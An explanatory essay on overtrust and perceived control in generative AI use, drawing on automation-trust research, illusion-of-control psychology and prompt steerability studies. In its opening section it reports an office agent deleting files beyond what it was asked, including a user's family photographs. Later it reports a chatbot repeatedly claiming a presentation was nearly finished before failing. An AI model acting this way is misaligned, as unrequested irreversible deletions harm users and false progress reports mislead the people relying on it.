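# Overtrust and Perceived Control in the Use of Generative AI Tools

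## What trust and control mean when the tool is generative

Generative AI tools produce text, images, code or actions from a user's instructions. Users direct them mostly in ordinary language, by typing requests (prompts) and adding standing rules, and in some products they can also approve or refuse an action before it happens. Overtrust means trusting such a tool more than its performance on the task warrants. Perceived control is how far users believe their own choices determine what the tool does, and they can overestimate this too. Someone can make either mistake without the other. A warning that the tool makes errors does little to help someone who already expects errors and feels sure of catching them.

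### A request to tidy a folder

The difference is easiest to see with an agent, a generative AI tool that takes actions, such as running commands or sending messages, over many steps. In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Cowork, an agent for office work. The user gives it access to a folder, such as a messy downloads folder, and it can then rename the files to match their contents, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Claude advances on more office worker tasks* (2026).

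In *Organize files across your desktop*, a worked example on Anthropic's site, a two-sentence prompt asks the agent to organise a desktop by what is in the files. The agent sorts more than 180 scattered items into five folders. It also deletes three junk files and four empty folders, and merges some backup folders into Documents. The prompt doesn't mention deleting or merging anything. Most people would probably be glad of both, but they would find out afterwards.

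Anyone who sends a request like this depends on four things, usually without asking about them: whether the tool can do the task, such as telling a receipt from a boarding pass; whether it will do what the user meant, since the user may think of files by client while the agent sorts them by type; what else it will do along the way; and whether the user can stop it or undo its changes.

A good answer to one of these questions is little evidence about the others. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* (2026) records the complaint of Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist who asked Cowork to organise his wife's desktop and delete temporary Office files. By his account, it also deleted a folder holding some 15 years of family photographs. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reported that the command bypassed the Trash and that standard recovery tools failed, but that Apple's support staff then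 helped him get the files back through iCloud. Futurism quoted a screenshot in which the model attributed the loss to a script that had force-deleted a folder it had wrongly treated as empty. That explanation is itself generated text, and the whole case rests on one user's report. If his report is accurate, the problem was not how well the agent sorted files but that it also deleted the photographs, in a way that was hard to undo.

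It is unclear what Davidov should have expected, because Anthropic has described the safeguard in several ways. In its launch announcement, *Cowork* (2026), Anthropic told users that the agent asks before "significant actions", and warned in the same passage that it might misread instructions and could delete local files. In the desktop example, the agent asks before deleting anything that "looks important". On the product page, *Claude Cowork*, Anthropic promises without qualification: "Deleting anything needs your approval." Asking only about what looks important depends on the model's judgement, whereas approval for every deletion sounds like a rule that software enforces. Users who had read different pages could reasonably hold different beliefs about how much control they had.

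### How a prompt becomes an action

The core of these tools is a language model, which works on tokens, numbers that stand for words or pieces of words. The model computes a probability for each token that could come next in a text. The software then draws one, a step engineers call sampling, adds it to the text and repeats the process. *Trust and Trustworthiness in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Carson, Luong and Seifert, 2025) illustrates sampling with the phrase "The sun rises in the", which a model may complete with "east" but at other times with "west", "morning" or even "bread".

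The user writes only part of the text that the model receives. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what OpenAI's coding agent Codex puts before the user's message. The prompt starts with a system message whose content OpenAI's server controls, followed by a list of the tools the model can call and instructions written for that particular model. It then describes what the agent may access, includes any standing instructions from the user's files, and names the folder the agent is working in. Each message has a role that determines its priority, with system messages ranking above developer messages and developer messages above the user's. Anyone can inspect much of this in Codex because OpenAI publishes the code. A business that builds a product on a model (the operator) can also put instructions in the higher-ranking roles, but its customers do not normally see them.

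The process then runs as a loop. The model produces either a final answer or a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names an action, such as listing the files in a folder. Ordinary software around the model carries out the action, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model produces a message without a tool call. Bolin notes that a single request can set off hundreds of calls. When the text grows too long, Codex automatically replaces it with a shorter version. A user who wrote "tidy this folder" supplied only one sentence, and late in a long job the model may be working from a condensed version of even that. The output includes any changes made on the disk as well as the closing message, such as "I added the file you asked for".

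The simplest reason the same words can give different results is sampling. A model's parameters do not change during use, and nothing carries over from one run to the next unless someone feeds it back in. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) therefore describes a repeated request as the same mapping with a fresh random draw. If the tool tidied a desktop well last week, that is evidence about the range of likely results, but it does not guarantee the same result this week.

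Developers can turn the randomness down by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the software take the most probable token every time, but in practice the outputs still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) reports an experiment that sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 put the physicist's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". The outputs differed because computers round as they add, so the order of addition can slightly change a sum, and that order depends on how many requests the server is handling together. In effect, one user's answer varies with other people's traffic. When the kernels (the low-level routines that do the sums) were rewritten to keep the order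 fixed, all 1,000 outputs matched, though they took longer to generate.

That divergence was harmless because Queens is in New York City, but in an agent, a small difference can lead to a different action. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) describes how two runs on the same software bug may inspect different files and arrive at differently designed fixes. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) used 19 office-style tasks, such as looking up contacts and scheduling meetings, and found that repeated runs typically called the same tools in the same order but filled in different values. That is fairly reassuring when the value is the wording of a calendar entry, but less so when it is the name of the folder to delete. According to the account Davidov was given, his agent used an ordinary command on the wrong place.

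Current agents can still be consistent on average. *EvoWeb* (2026) repeated a full evaluation of coding agents on 32 web applications three times, and the average grade of Anthropic's Fable 5 had a standard deviation of 0.004. The noisiest models varied by about 0.025. But an average over many tasks can stay stable while individual results vary widely, and a user with one folder cares about the individual result.

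Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure consistency separately from accuracy. They run each task several times, take the share of successes p, compute (2p − 1)², and average over tasks. An agent that always succeeds on half its tasks and always fails on the other half scores 1, while an agent that succeeds half the time on every task scores 0. Both are 50 per cent accurate, but a user can learn which tasks to hand over only with the consistent agent. Across 15 models and 24 months of releases, Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability, which includes consistency, had improved far less than accuracy.

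### Trust, reliance and calibration

The vocabulary for these problems comes from research on autopilots, alarms and factory controllers. In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley distinguished the use of automation, which is an operator's voluntary decision to switch it on or off, from misuse, disuse and abuse. Misuse is overreliance, which leads people to monitor badly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped, commonly because of false alarms. Suppose a fault occurs in one hour out of a thousand, and a detector sounds for every fault but also in one per cent of the fault-free hours. About ten of every eleven alarms will be false, and operators will learn to ignore the detector even though it catches every fault. Abuse is when designers and managers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the human operator.

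*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) uses trust to explain why people misuse and disuse automation. As an example of misuse, it describes how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry them off course until the ship ran aground. It illustrates disuse with some paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. The paper defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that someone or something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trust guides reliance, which is a behaviour, but does not determine it. For example, an operator may trust a system and still leave it off because setting it up takes too long.

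Trust in a generative AI tool is the user's expectation that it will do what they need, and reliance is accepting an output or letting an action proceed. Calibration is the match between what the user believes about the tool and how it performs. Lee and See describe overtrust as trust that exceeds the tool's capabilities and distrust as trust that falls short of them. They also distinguish resolution, which is how precisely a person's trust tracks differences in capability, from specificity, which is whether the person trusts particular functions at particular moments or the system as a whole. A user with specific trust might let Cowork rename screenshots unsupervised but never let it run a delete command.

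A trusting disposition is different from overtrust. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment on people's complacency towards automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a complacency scale caught 53.4 per cent of its failures, compared with 18.7 per cent for low scorers. This is one surprising result, which Lee and See treat as a lead worth following up, but it is a reason not to infer overtrust from a personality questionnaire.

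A bad outcome does not prove overtrust either. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a 2024 review for Microsoft by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, defines overreliance as accepting incorrect outputs and under-reliance as ignoring correct ones. It points out that most studies assume someone knows which outputs are correct, and that each output is wholly right or wholly wrong. A tidied desktop fits neither assumption. For generative tools, the review favours Fok and Weld's test of whether it was reasonable, at the time, to expect the tool to do better than the user. If a person who is right 60 per cent of the time defers to a system that is right 99.999 per cent of the time, the decision is sound even when the system makes a rare error. By that test, the lost photographs do not establish that Davidov overtrusted Cowork. One would need to know how often such an agent deletes the wrong folder, which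 a single case cannot show, and weigh that against how serious the loss is.

### Perceived and actual control

One widely used definition, which Lee and See quote from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, describes trust as accepting vulnerability to another party "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that party". By this definition, people can trust something they cannot control, as airline passengers do when they fly.

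Actual control is how far a user's instructions and interventions move the outcome towards what the user wants, and it includes being able to stop the tool and undo its changes. A user who perceives more control than they have is under an illusion of control, which psychologists studied long before chatbots.

An accountant and a photographer might give the same agent similar folders to organize. The accountant expects it to misfile her invoices, so she watches every step with her hand near the stop button and feels in control. She does not overtrust the agent, but her sense of control is partly illusory because a delete command can finish before she has read it. The photographer trusts the agent to sort pictures very well, but he has found that no wording gets it to follow his own scheme, so he gives it a copy of the folder and leaves it unattended. Because he kept the originals, he has more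 actual control over the worst outcome than she does.

The accountant needs a backup, or a limit on what the agent can delete. Telling her that agents make mistakes would change nothing, because she already believes it.

### What changes with open-ended language

Much of the older research could treat control as engaging the automation or taking over from it. Lee and See acknowledged that this simplified systems with many modes, but a manual could still list those modes. Specific trust is harder to form with a prompt box because it has no list of named functions to trust. The user must learn from experience where one function, such as renaming, ends and another, such as deleting, begins.

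The user also often has to state goals that would otherwise go unstated, such as the right tone for a message to a senior colleague. In *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI* (2024), Tankelevitch, Kewenig and colleagues compare the user to a manager who delegates to a team and must know what they want, break it into tasks and judge what comes back. Conventional software enforces some of this, for example by rejecting a form with an empty required field. A generative tool returns something plausible whether the prompt is "tidy this folder" or a page of exact filing rules. The vague request produces no error message, so the user gets no sign of how much they left for the model to fill in.

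Failure is also harder to learn from. Tankelevitch and colleagues observe that poor output may result from an unclear prompt, the wrong settings, a kind of task the system does badly, or chance. They discuss a study by Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues in which non-experts tried to improve a chatbot by prompting it. Participants drew firm conclusions from a few attempts and avoided effective prompts even after the interviewer had demonstrated them.

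Success is ambiguous in the same way. When a user rewrites a prompt and gets a better result, the improvement may come from the new wording or from random variation in the output. To find out which helped, they would have to run both versions several times, and hardly anyone does that for a routine task.

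## Perceived control: what people believe about their influence

Someone who thinks that rewriting a prompt improved the answer is making a judgement about cause and effect. Psychologists have studied such judgements since the 1970s, mostly with lotteries, buttons and lights, and they still disagree about how often people get them wrong and whether people tend to overestimate or underestimate their influence.

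### Langer's lottery tickets

Langer (1975) introduced the term "illusion of control" in *The Illusion of Control*, defining it as the expectation of succeeding with a probability "inappropriately higher than the objective probability would warrant". Langer thought people treat chance as skill when a game of chance has features that normally go with skill, and named four: competition, choice, familiarity and involvement.

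*Deployment of Personal Luck* describes the best-known experiment, in which an experimenter sold people lottery tickets at their workplaces. Some buyers picked their own ticket, while others took the one the experimenter gave them. Before the draw, the experimenter asked what they would sell the ticket back for. Every ticket had the same chance of winning, but buyers who had chosen theirs wanted $8.67 and the others wanted $1.96, according to *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?* (Monson, James and colleagues, 2024).

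Clark and Wohl (2021) describe another of Langer's experiments, on involvement. Some participants dealt with their lottery ticket over successive days and others only on the day they bought it. On the day of the draw, they could all swap it for one in a lottery with obviously better odds. In the more involved group, 64 per cent kept their original ticket, compared with 32 per cent of the others. This is more striking than a high asking price because keeping the ticket meant accepting a worse chance of winning. However, people may also get attached to a ticket they have had for a while.

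Langer's definition of the illusion of control is about the chance of success and doesn't mention influence. A person can be too confident of winning without believing that they affect the draw. Likewise, a user who is sure of getting a good answer from a chatbot may trust the tool or their own prompt.

### Does choosing create the illusion?

Langer's choice experiment has not replicated well. A blog post, *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), quotes a 1995 paper by Kühberger and colleagues, who ran four experiments to replicate the effect and failed each time. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) expected the effect to be robust, but their 17 experiments with 10,825 participants are the largest challenge to it.

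Critics of Langer's lottery study pointed out that the price someone asks for a ticket is a poor measure of what they believe about its odds. The tickets showed football players, letters or symbols, so people who chose their ticket may simply have liked it more. They may also have expected to feel worse if they sold a ticket they had picked and it won.

Klusowski and colleagues therefore asked about the odds more directly. In one experiment, participants either chose three numbers from one to six or received three at random, and won 20 cents if the computer drew one of their numbers. They rated how likely they felt they were to win on a nine-point scale. Those who chose averaged 5.49, and those given numbers averaged 5.45. Other experiments used bets, a roulette wheel, lotteries with unknown odds, and identical-looking chocolates. None of the first nine experiments showed an effect of choice.

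To check whether their measures were too crude to detect an effect, the researchers ran a lottery in which the numbers had different, known chances of winning, from 10 to 60 per cent, so that choosing really helped. Participants could bet up to 50 cents, and they responded to this real control. Those who chose their number bet 25 cents on average, while the others bet 20. When all the numbers had the same chance, both groups bet 18 cents.

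A small difference did appear when participants estimated the percentage chance that each of several identical boxes held a dollar. With three boxes, choosers gave their own box a 35.6 per cent chance and the others 32.1 per cent. Klusowski and colleagues trace this to beliefs that people held before they chose. Someone who thinks the middle box is lucky will take it if they can choose, and will rate their own box highly. If the computer assigns the box, they get the middle one only a third of the time. Choosers are therefore more confident on average, even though choosing has not changed anyone's beliefs. In the last two experiments, some participants gave percentages before anyone had a box. Of these, 33 per cent in one experiment and 26 per cent in the other rated the boxes unequally, despite being told that the odds were equal. People who had just chosen rated their favourite box no higher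 than people who gave percentages beforehand.

Monson and colleagues repeated the last of these experiments with 3,064 people on a different recruitment platform. The share who gave unequal odds was 22.0 per cent after choosing a box, 22.2 per cent after receiving one, and 20.7 per cent before either. Their Bayes factor analysis found the data 50 times more probable if choosing and receiving made no difference than if they did. Superstition, such as agreeing that horoscopes are right too often for coincidence, did predict unequal odds.

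The extra choices in a chatbot with more settings therefore do not necessarily give users an illusion of control. But neither team tested familiarity, competition or involvement, which are also part of Langer's theory, and Monson and colleagues note that their task was a single draw that asked very little of people. Revising a prompt for an hour is much more involving, so Langer's involvement experiment is probably the closer parallel.

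### Errors in both directions

Another drawback of using a lottery as a test is that people have no control over it, so any error in estimating their control must be an overestimate. Gino, Sharek and Moore (2011), in *Keeping the illusion of control under control*, argued that this had misled researchers. In their account, people estimate their control imperfectly, overestimating it when they have little and underestimating it when they have a lot.

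In one task from *The illusion of the illusion of control* (Collins, 2016), participants clicked a mouse to change the colour of a screen. They tended to overestimate their control when clicks worked 0 or 15 per cent of the time, underestimated it when clicks worked 85 per cent of the time, and judged it accurately when every click worked.

Uncertainty alone could produce this pattern. Suppose someone with no general tendency to flatter themselves starts from a guess of 50 per cent and moves halfway towards the truth as evidence comes in. If clicks work 10 per cent of the time, they will say 30, and if clicks work 90 per cent of the time, they will say 70. The measuring scale can add to the problem. As its title indicates, *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon* finds that scales running in only one direction exaggerate how much people see causes that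 aren't there.

The 2011 data are in question. Moore, who never had access to the raw data, stated in April 2024 that Gino had handled all the data files for this paper. The statement appears on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors report where the data in their joint papers came from. Moore also reported a direct replication of Study 2, whose results largely agree with the original. The replication supports the account better than the original data do, and the point about lotteries holds regardless of the data.

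People who claim control they lack may still be responding closely to the evidence. In *Illusions of control without delusions of grandeur* (Yon, Bunce and Press, 2020), 48 adults moved a hand they couldn't see in a circle while watching a dot on a screen. On half the trials the dot followed the hand, and on the rest it replayed a movement from an earlier trial. Participants claimed control on 88 per cent of the trials where they had it and on 36 per cent of those where they didn't. They made most of the false claims when the dot happened to move much as their hand had. A statistical model based only on that resemblance explained the errors about as well as one that also included a general tendency to claim control.

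Generated text should often match a request by chance, as when a user adds "make it warmer" and the next draft happens to be slightly warmer.

### Measuring control as a difference

To say how much an action matters, one has to know what would have happened without it. Researchers who study how people learn about causes use a measure called contingency, written ΔP:

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

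ΔP is the probability of an outcome when a person acts minus its probability when they don't. *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory* (Chow, Colagiuri and Livesey, 2019) sets out how to compute it from four counts. Let a be the number of times the person acted and the outcome followed, b the times they acted and it didn't, c the times the outcome happened without the action, and d the times neither occurred. Then ΔP = a/(a + b) − c/(c + d). A positive value means the action makes the outcome more likely, a negative value means the action makes it less likely, and zero means the action has no effect.

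Moore's blog post *Illusions of Control* uses the example of a lift's "close door" button, which Moore says is disconnected in most buildings. The doors close after every press, so the button seems to work to the person pressing it, and the first term of ΔP is 1. The doors also close when nobody presses the button, so the second term is also 1 and ΔP is zero.

People are fairly good at judging ΔP when an action raises or lowers the chance of an outcome. They make errors more consistently when ΔP is zero, especially when the outcome is frequent. In an experiment by Alloy and Abramson, which Chow and colleagues describe, participants pressed a button that had no effect on a green light. They were more likely to overestimate their control when the light came on often than when it came on rarely.

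Here is a hypothetical example with prompts. A user gets a mediocre draft and wants a better one. Rewriting the prompt produces a better draft 60 per cent of the time. Running the old prompt again, unchanged, produces a better draft 50 per cent of the time. Over 100 attempts of each kind, the expected counts are:

| | Better draft | No better |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the prompt | 60 | 40 |
| Rerun it unchanged | 50 | 50 |

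ΔP is 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10, so the rewrite raises the success rate by 10 percentage points. But a user who always rewrites sees only the top row. They succeed in most attempts, and they can't tell from that experience that 50 of the 60 successes would have been expected without the rewrite.

Occasionally rerunning prompts wouldn't help users much in judging whether a rewrite worked. If a rewrite raised a prompt's success rate from 50 to 60 per cent, users would need nearly 400 runs of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. If it raised the rate to 90 per cent, they would need about 20 runs of each. Users can therefore learn from ordinary experience which changes make a big difference, but they can hardly detect small improvements this way.

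A user's control also depends on the outcome. Someone who asks for a sonnet about a harbour will nearly always get one, and would almost never get one without asking, so ΔP for the poem's subject is close to 1. ΔP for whether a second prompt improves the poem may be close to zero. If the pattern that Gino and colleagues describe applies to prompting, users would slightly underestimate their control over the subject and overestimate how much their revisions improve the poem. ΔP also leaves out the other part of actual control, which is the ability to stop the tool and undo its changes.

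### What users of generative AI report

The user in the example goes wrong by not knowing what the same prompt would produce if run again, and there is some evidence that real users hold false beliefs about this. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people use Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's Edge browser, to look up the health effects of an ingredient and plan a weekend visit to a city. Participants felt that rewording a question would change the answer. They also commonly believed that asking the same question again later would produce the same answer, as long as Copilot's sources hadn't changed.

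The second belief is false because outputs are sampled. Together, the two beliefs would lead users to greatly overestimate the effect of a rewrite. A user who thinks an unchanged prompt must return the same mediocre draft in effect sets P(better draft | rerun) to zero. In the hypothetical example, they would credit the rewrite with all 60 points instead of 10. Seymour and colleagues didn't ask anyone for such numbers, so this is an inference from what participants said about repeated questions.

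The participants' strategies also conflicted. Some wrote prompts as descriptively as possible, some kept them direct and concise, and some split a task into several short questions. They had learned these habits mainly by trial and error or from friends and social media, and nobody mentioned guidance from the companies that make the tools. Each habit may suit some tasks, but a few lucky answers could make almost any of them look effective. Participants often blamed themselves when Copilot fell short, perhaps because they believed better wording would have worked. The participants were all students at one university. Several listed Bard among the chatbots they had used, a name Google dropped in early 2024, so the interviews may be much older than the paper.

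Survey evidence on perceived control is broader but less specific. In *AI and Agency*, Iyer, Xu and colleagues (2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of Americans who use generative AI. They distinguish process control (control over the experience of using the tool) from outcome control (whether people gain the capabilities they want). Users who felt more able to shape a model's outputs perceived more control over the experience and reported greater gains in capability. These are all self-reports, so skilled users may really have more control and greater gains, or cheerful respondents may rate everything highly.

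Some people don't feel that prompting gives them much control. In *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (2026), a small study of people who use AI for creative work, participants most often defined a sense of agency as control over the process. They rated the effect of their current tools as about neutral, with averages between 3.00 and 3.13 on a five-point scale with a midpoint of 3.

*GazeCopilot* (2025) tested a coding assistant with prompts that software generated from where programmers were looking, and found no significant difference in perceived control across three versions. This is weak evidence against the idea that people feel in control because they are involved in writing the prompt, though the study could have missed a small drop.

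The most detailed interviews are in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which studied 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore between April and July 2025, using video diaries and long interviews in homes and offices. Participants often linked their use of AI to a greater ability to shape their lives, and for many of them this outweighed worries about accuracy and reliability. Google funded the work and employs several of the researchers.

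One participant, a business owner, asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly reported that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She made the presentation herself and kept using the chatbot. A medical student received a made-up figure in some investment advice and laughed it off. "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place," he said. By his account he wasn't overtrusting the tool, and he kept using it because he thought it useful on balance. A salesman said he would accept a small chance of error when a mistake would have minor consequences. That is a sensible rule, provided he judges both the chance of error and its consequences correctly.

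Beacock and colleagues define agency as a sense of capacity to act in the world and say it can't be reduced to a feeling of control over the technology, so this isn't evidence that people feel in control of chatbots. The business owner felt more capable in life even though she could not get the chatbot to finish her slides. The researchers also acknowledge that some of the gains may be illusory. Some participants with settled lives and firm confidence in their own abilities felt no change.

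Other users openly doubt how much their instructions influence the tool. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) asked people about system prompts, which the company behind a product usually writes. Of the respondents, 20.2 per cent wanted to set one through a list of preferences, without writing it from scratch. One respondent did not want to act as a developer and "would not feel confident on what my changes would do". Petridis and Liu (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, found that people who give an AI a long task write rigid, exhaustive instructions because they think it struggles to infer what they mean and to set priorities. These users expect the tool to stray from what they want, but they could still be overestimating how much the extra instructions help.

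Experienced programmers seem reluctant to give up control. According to *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), they enjoy working with coding agents but prefer to lead the conversation when brainstorming. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 and found that they step in when an agent misunderstands the task, picks an unsuitable approach or changes more than they asked. When the researchers asked what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, more than half of the responses called for limits on what agents can do, or for actions that developers can observe or undo. For these developers, control depends heavily on limits and the ability to undo. The sample came from social media, referrals and a paid survey platform, so it doesn't represent developers in general.

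### Testing whether felt control is mistaken

Surveys and interviews like these are good evidence of how much control people feel they have, but they can't show that the feeling is wrong. An expert who can steer a model and a novice who has had a week of lucky results may both rate their control four out of five. To identify an illusion of control, an experimenter has to know how much control a person actually has and be able to adjust it, and *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control* observes that this is almost never possible outside the laboratory.

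Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* compares how well people think they understand AI with what they know about it, but does not make a similar comparison for control. In its survey, 5,154 US adults judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate. Among daily users, 82 per cent said they understood the basics of how AI works, but on average they got 49 per cent of the statements right. For all respondents, the figures were 59 and 48 per cent. If the only possible answers were "accurate" and "inaccurate", guessing would score 50 per cent on average. This is a real gap between confidence and knowledge, but it may not extend to control, since many people drive well without knowing how an engine works.

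Some newer studies examine felt control over time. Sarraf and Iden (2026), in *Agency Over Time*, plan a four-week experiment with a writing assistant, varying how far users can steer it and whether the user or the system initiates. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) followed people through a month of chats with an AI companion, then showed them in stages how the companion worked, to see how this changed their view of who had been steering the chats. Both designs can show what makes people feel more or less in control, but neither, as described, compares that feeling with a measure of their actual control.

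Comparing what happens with and without an action is easier with generative AI than in most of life, because anyone can run the old prompt again. Researchers have already measured what users' prompt edits achieve by comparing them with blind edits, but they don't seem to have collected the same users' own estimates. After a user rewrites a prompt, an experimenter could ask how often the user expects the old and new prompts to each give a good result, then run both a few hundred times and have someone who doesn't know which prompt produced which output grade them. The user's error would be the difference between the expected and measured ΔP, where ΔP is the new prompt's success rate minus the old one's.

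In a placebo version, equivalent to the disconnected lift button, the software would sometimes discard the user's edit without telling them and rerun the original prompt. The experimenter would record how often people still thought their edit had helped. The study should also include edits with large real effects, because a study limited to useless edits could detect only overestimates of influence, as was the case with the lotteries.

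Agents need a separate test of whether users can stop them in time. Users could predict how many unwanted deletions they will catch, then try to catch them as an agent works at its normal speed in a disposable folder.

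## Steerability: how well users can get the output they want

Researchers can measure how well prompts work, independently of users' beliefs, by giving people a target and checking how close their results come to it. Image generators suit this method well because a stranger can judge in seconds whether two pictures match. Two large experiments of this kind seem to have conflicting results on how much rewording a prompt helps.

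### Producible and reachable

Suppose someone asks an image model for a brewery logo and dislikes everything it returns. Perhaps the model can't draw the logo they have in mind. Or perhaps it can, but nothing they type brings that logo out. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, split the user's disappointment into a producibility gap, which comes from the limits of what the model can make, and a steerability gap, which comes from the difficulty of getting the model to make it:

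max r(X) − r(h) = [max r(X) − max r(S)] + [max r(S) − r(h)]

shortfall = producibility gap + steerability gap

Here r is the score this user would give an output, X is the set of all possible outputs, S is the set of outputs the model can produce, and h is the output the user ends up with. If the ideal logo would score 100, the best logo the model could draw would score 80, and the logo the user got scores 50, then the shortfall of 50 consists of a producibility gap of 20 and a steerability gap of 30. A more capable model might close the producibility gap, but the steerability gap depends on how the user and the model communicate.

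High steerability has little value on its own. A model that always returned the same picture would be perfectly steerable, because every user would get the best picture it could produce. Vafa and colleagues tested a less extreme restriction by limiting a Stable Diffusion model to a few random seeds, the numbers that set the noise from which it starts a picture. People got closer to their targets, but the model could no longer come as close to pictures made by other models.

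Researchers normally don't know how a user would score every output or what the model's best output would be. The study avoided both problems by having a model make a picture and then asking people to recreate it with the same model. The task determines the score of any picture x as r(x) = −d(g, x), where g is the goal image and d is the distance between two pictures as judged by other people. The highest possible score is zero, for g itself, and because the model has already made g, the highest score within S is also zero. The producibility gap is therefore 0 − 0 = 0, and the whole shortfall is d(g, h), the distance between the goal and the user's picture h.

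This measure slightly understates how steerable the models are. Each goal image came from one caption and one seed, so a user who guessed the caption word for word would still get a different picture from a new seed. Some of the measured gap is therefore due to chance, and no prompt could remove it. Letting users choose seeds made no significant difference, but the unrestricted Stable Diffusion model has more than four billion seeds, and nobody told users which one to try. It would be useful to rerun the original captions with new seeds and compare the results with the goal images.

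### Five attempts at one picture

The study covered ten image models, including OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 and four versions of Stable Diffusion. Its 277 participants tried to reproduce 554 goal images. They had five attempts at each and saw the result of every prompt before writing the next. Other people who rated the reproductions said they would be dissatisfied with 60 per cent of them, very dissatisfied with 27 per cent, and very satisfied with only 10 per cent.

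Repeated attempts helped a little. Raters found the fifth picture closer to the goal than the first in 62 per cent of cases, compared with an expected 50 per cent if the edits had no effect. The rate ranged from 51 per cent for Stable Diffusion 3 Large to 74 per cent for Photon Flash, but some of that spread is noise because the standard error was about four points per model.

A sensible user keeps their best picture, which may not be the last. Participants' best pictures scored 23 per cent higher than their first on DreamSim, an automatic measure designed to mirror human judgements of similarity. This gain could come from chance rather than learning, because the best of five random draws would also usually beat the first. To find out how much variation alone could achieve, the researchers gave the language model GPT-4o the first prompts from 100 of these attempts and asked it for more detailed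 variations, without showing it the goal or any of the pictures. The best pictures from its prompts achieved 52 per cent of the human improvement when it made as many rewrites as the participants had, and 87 per cent when it made 20.

The blind rewrites weren't a pure test of chance, because adding detail may help with these models whatever the target. Rerunning the first prompt unchanged would be a stricter control, and is the comparison ΔP requires. The participants did better than the blind rewrites given the same number of attempts, so they were steering to some extent. But anyone who judged their skill by the difference between their first picture and their best would credit themselves with about twice the improvement they had caused.

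Some failures came from the model rather than the user. In another test, judges saw a prompt, the goal image and the picture the prompt had produced, and chose which picture the prompt described better. They chose the goal for 54 per cent of first prompts and 62 per cent of fifth prompts. If the model had drawn exactly what each prompt described, the prompt should have fitted its own picture at least as well as the goal, and judges would have chosen the goal no more than half the time. The 54 per cent is weak evidence of a problem, but the 62 per cent suggests that participants were adding correct details that the model didn't draw. The Copilot users who blamed their own wording for poor answers may sometimes have been wrong to do so.

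### Better prompts for a better model

Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, give a more encouraging account of prompting. In December 2023 they randomly assigned people to DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 rewriting each prompt. Participants didn't know which version they had or that anything might alter their prompts. Each of the 1,893 people in the final sample tried to recreate one of 15 images, using at least ten prompts in up to 25 minutes. The best fifth earned a bonus worth twice the basic payment.

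The researchers used CLIP, a neural network, to convert each picture and the target image into lists of numbers, then scored the picture by how similar the two lists were. They generated ten pictures from every prompt and averaged the scores to reduce the effect of chance. People using DALL-E 3 scored 0.0164 higher than people using DALL-E 2, or about 0.19 standard deviations. Their prompts were also 24 per cent longer, with about the same proportion of nouns and adjectives, so the extra words were probably not padding.

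To separate the effect of the model from the effect of the prompts, Jahani and colleagues ran each group's prompts on the other group's model. Let Q be the average score, D2 and D3 the two models, and P2 and P3 the prompts written by people using each of them:

Q(D3, P3) − Q(D2, P2) = [Q(D3, P2) − Q(D2, P2)] + [Q(D3, P3) − Q(D3, P2)]

total gain = gain from the model + gain from the prompts

Running the old prompts on DALL-E 3 instead of DALL-E 2 raised the score by 0.0084, or 51 per cent of the total gain. Switching to prompts written for DALL-E 3 added another 0.0079, or 48 per cent. The researchers estimated the three quantities separately, so the two parts don't add up exactly to the total. On DALL-E 2, the prompts written for DALL-E 3 did no better than the old ones, so their extra detail helped only when the model could use it.

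When GPT-4 silently rewrote users' prompts, DALL-E 3's advantage shrank by 58 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 40 to 76). GPT-4 often added details or changed phrasing in ways that didn't help users copy a particular picture. The true reduction could be larger, because OpenAI's interface to DALL-E 3 rewrote prompts by default and the researchers could suppress most, but not all, of this rewriting in the comparison group.

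Hidden rewriting also makes it harder for users to learn from changing their prompts. A user who changes "red roof" to "dark red roof" and compares the two pictures thinks that one word has changed, when GPT-4 may have expanded the two prompts into quite different descriptions. The experiment didn't measure how much control people felt they had, but they could draw the wrong conclusions about the effect of their own wording. Vafa and colleagues used the same OpenAI interface. If they left its default on, it also rewrote their DALL-E 3 participants' prompts.

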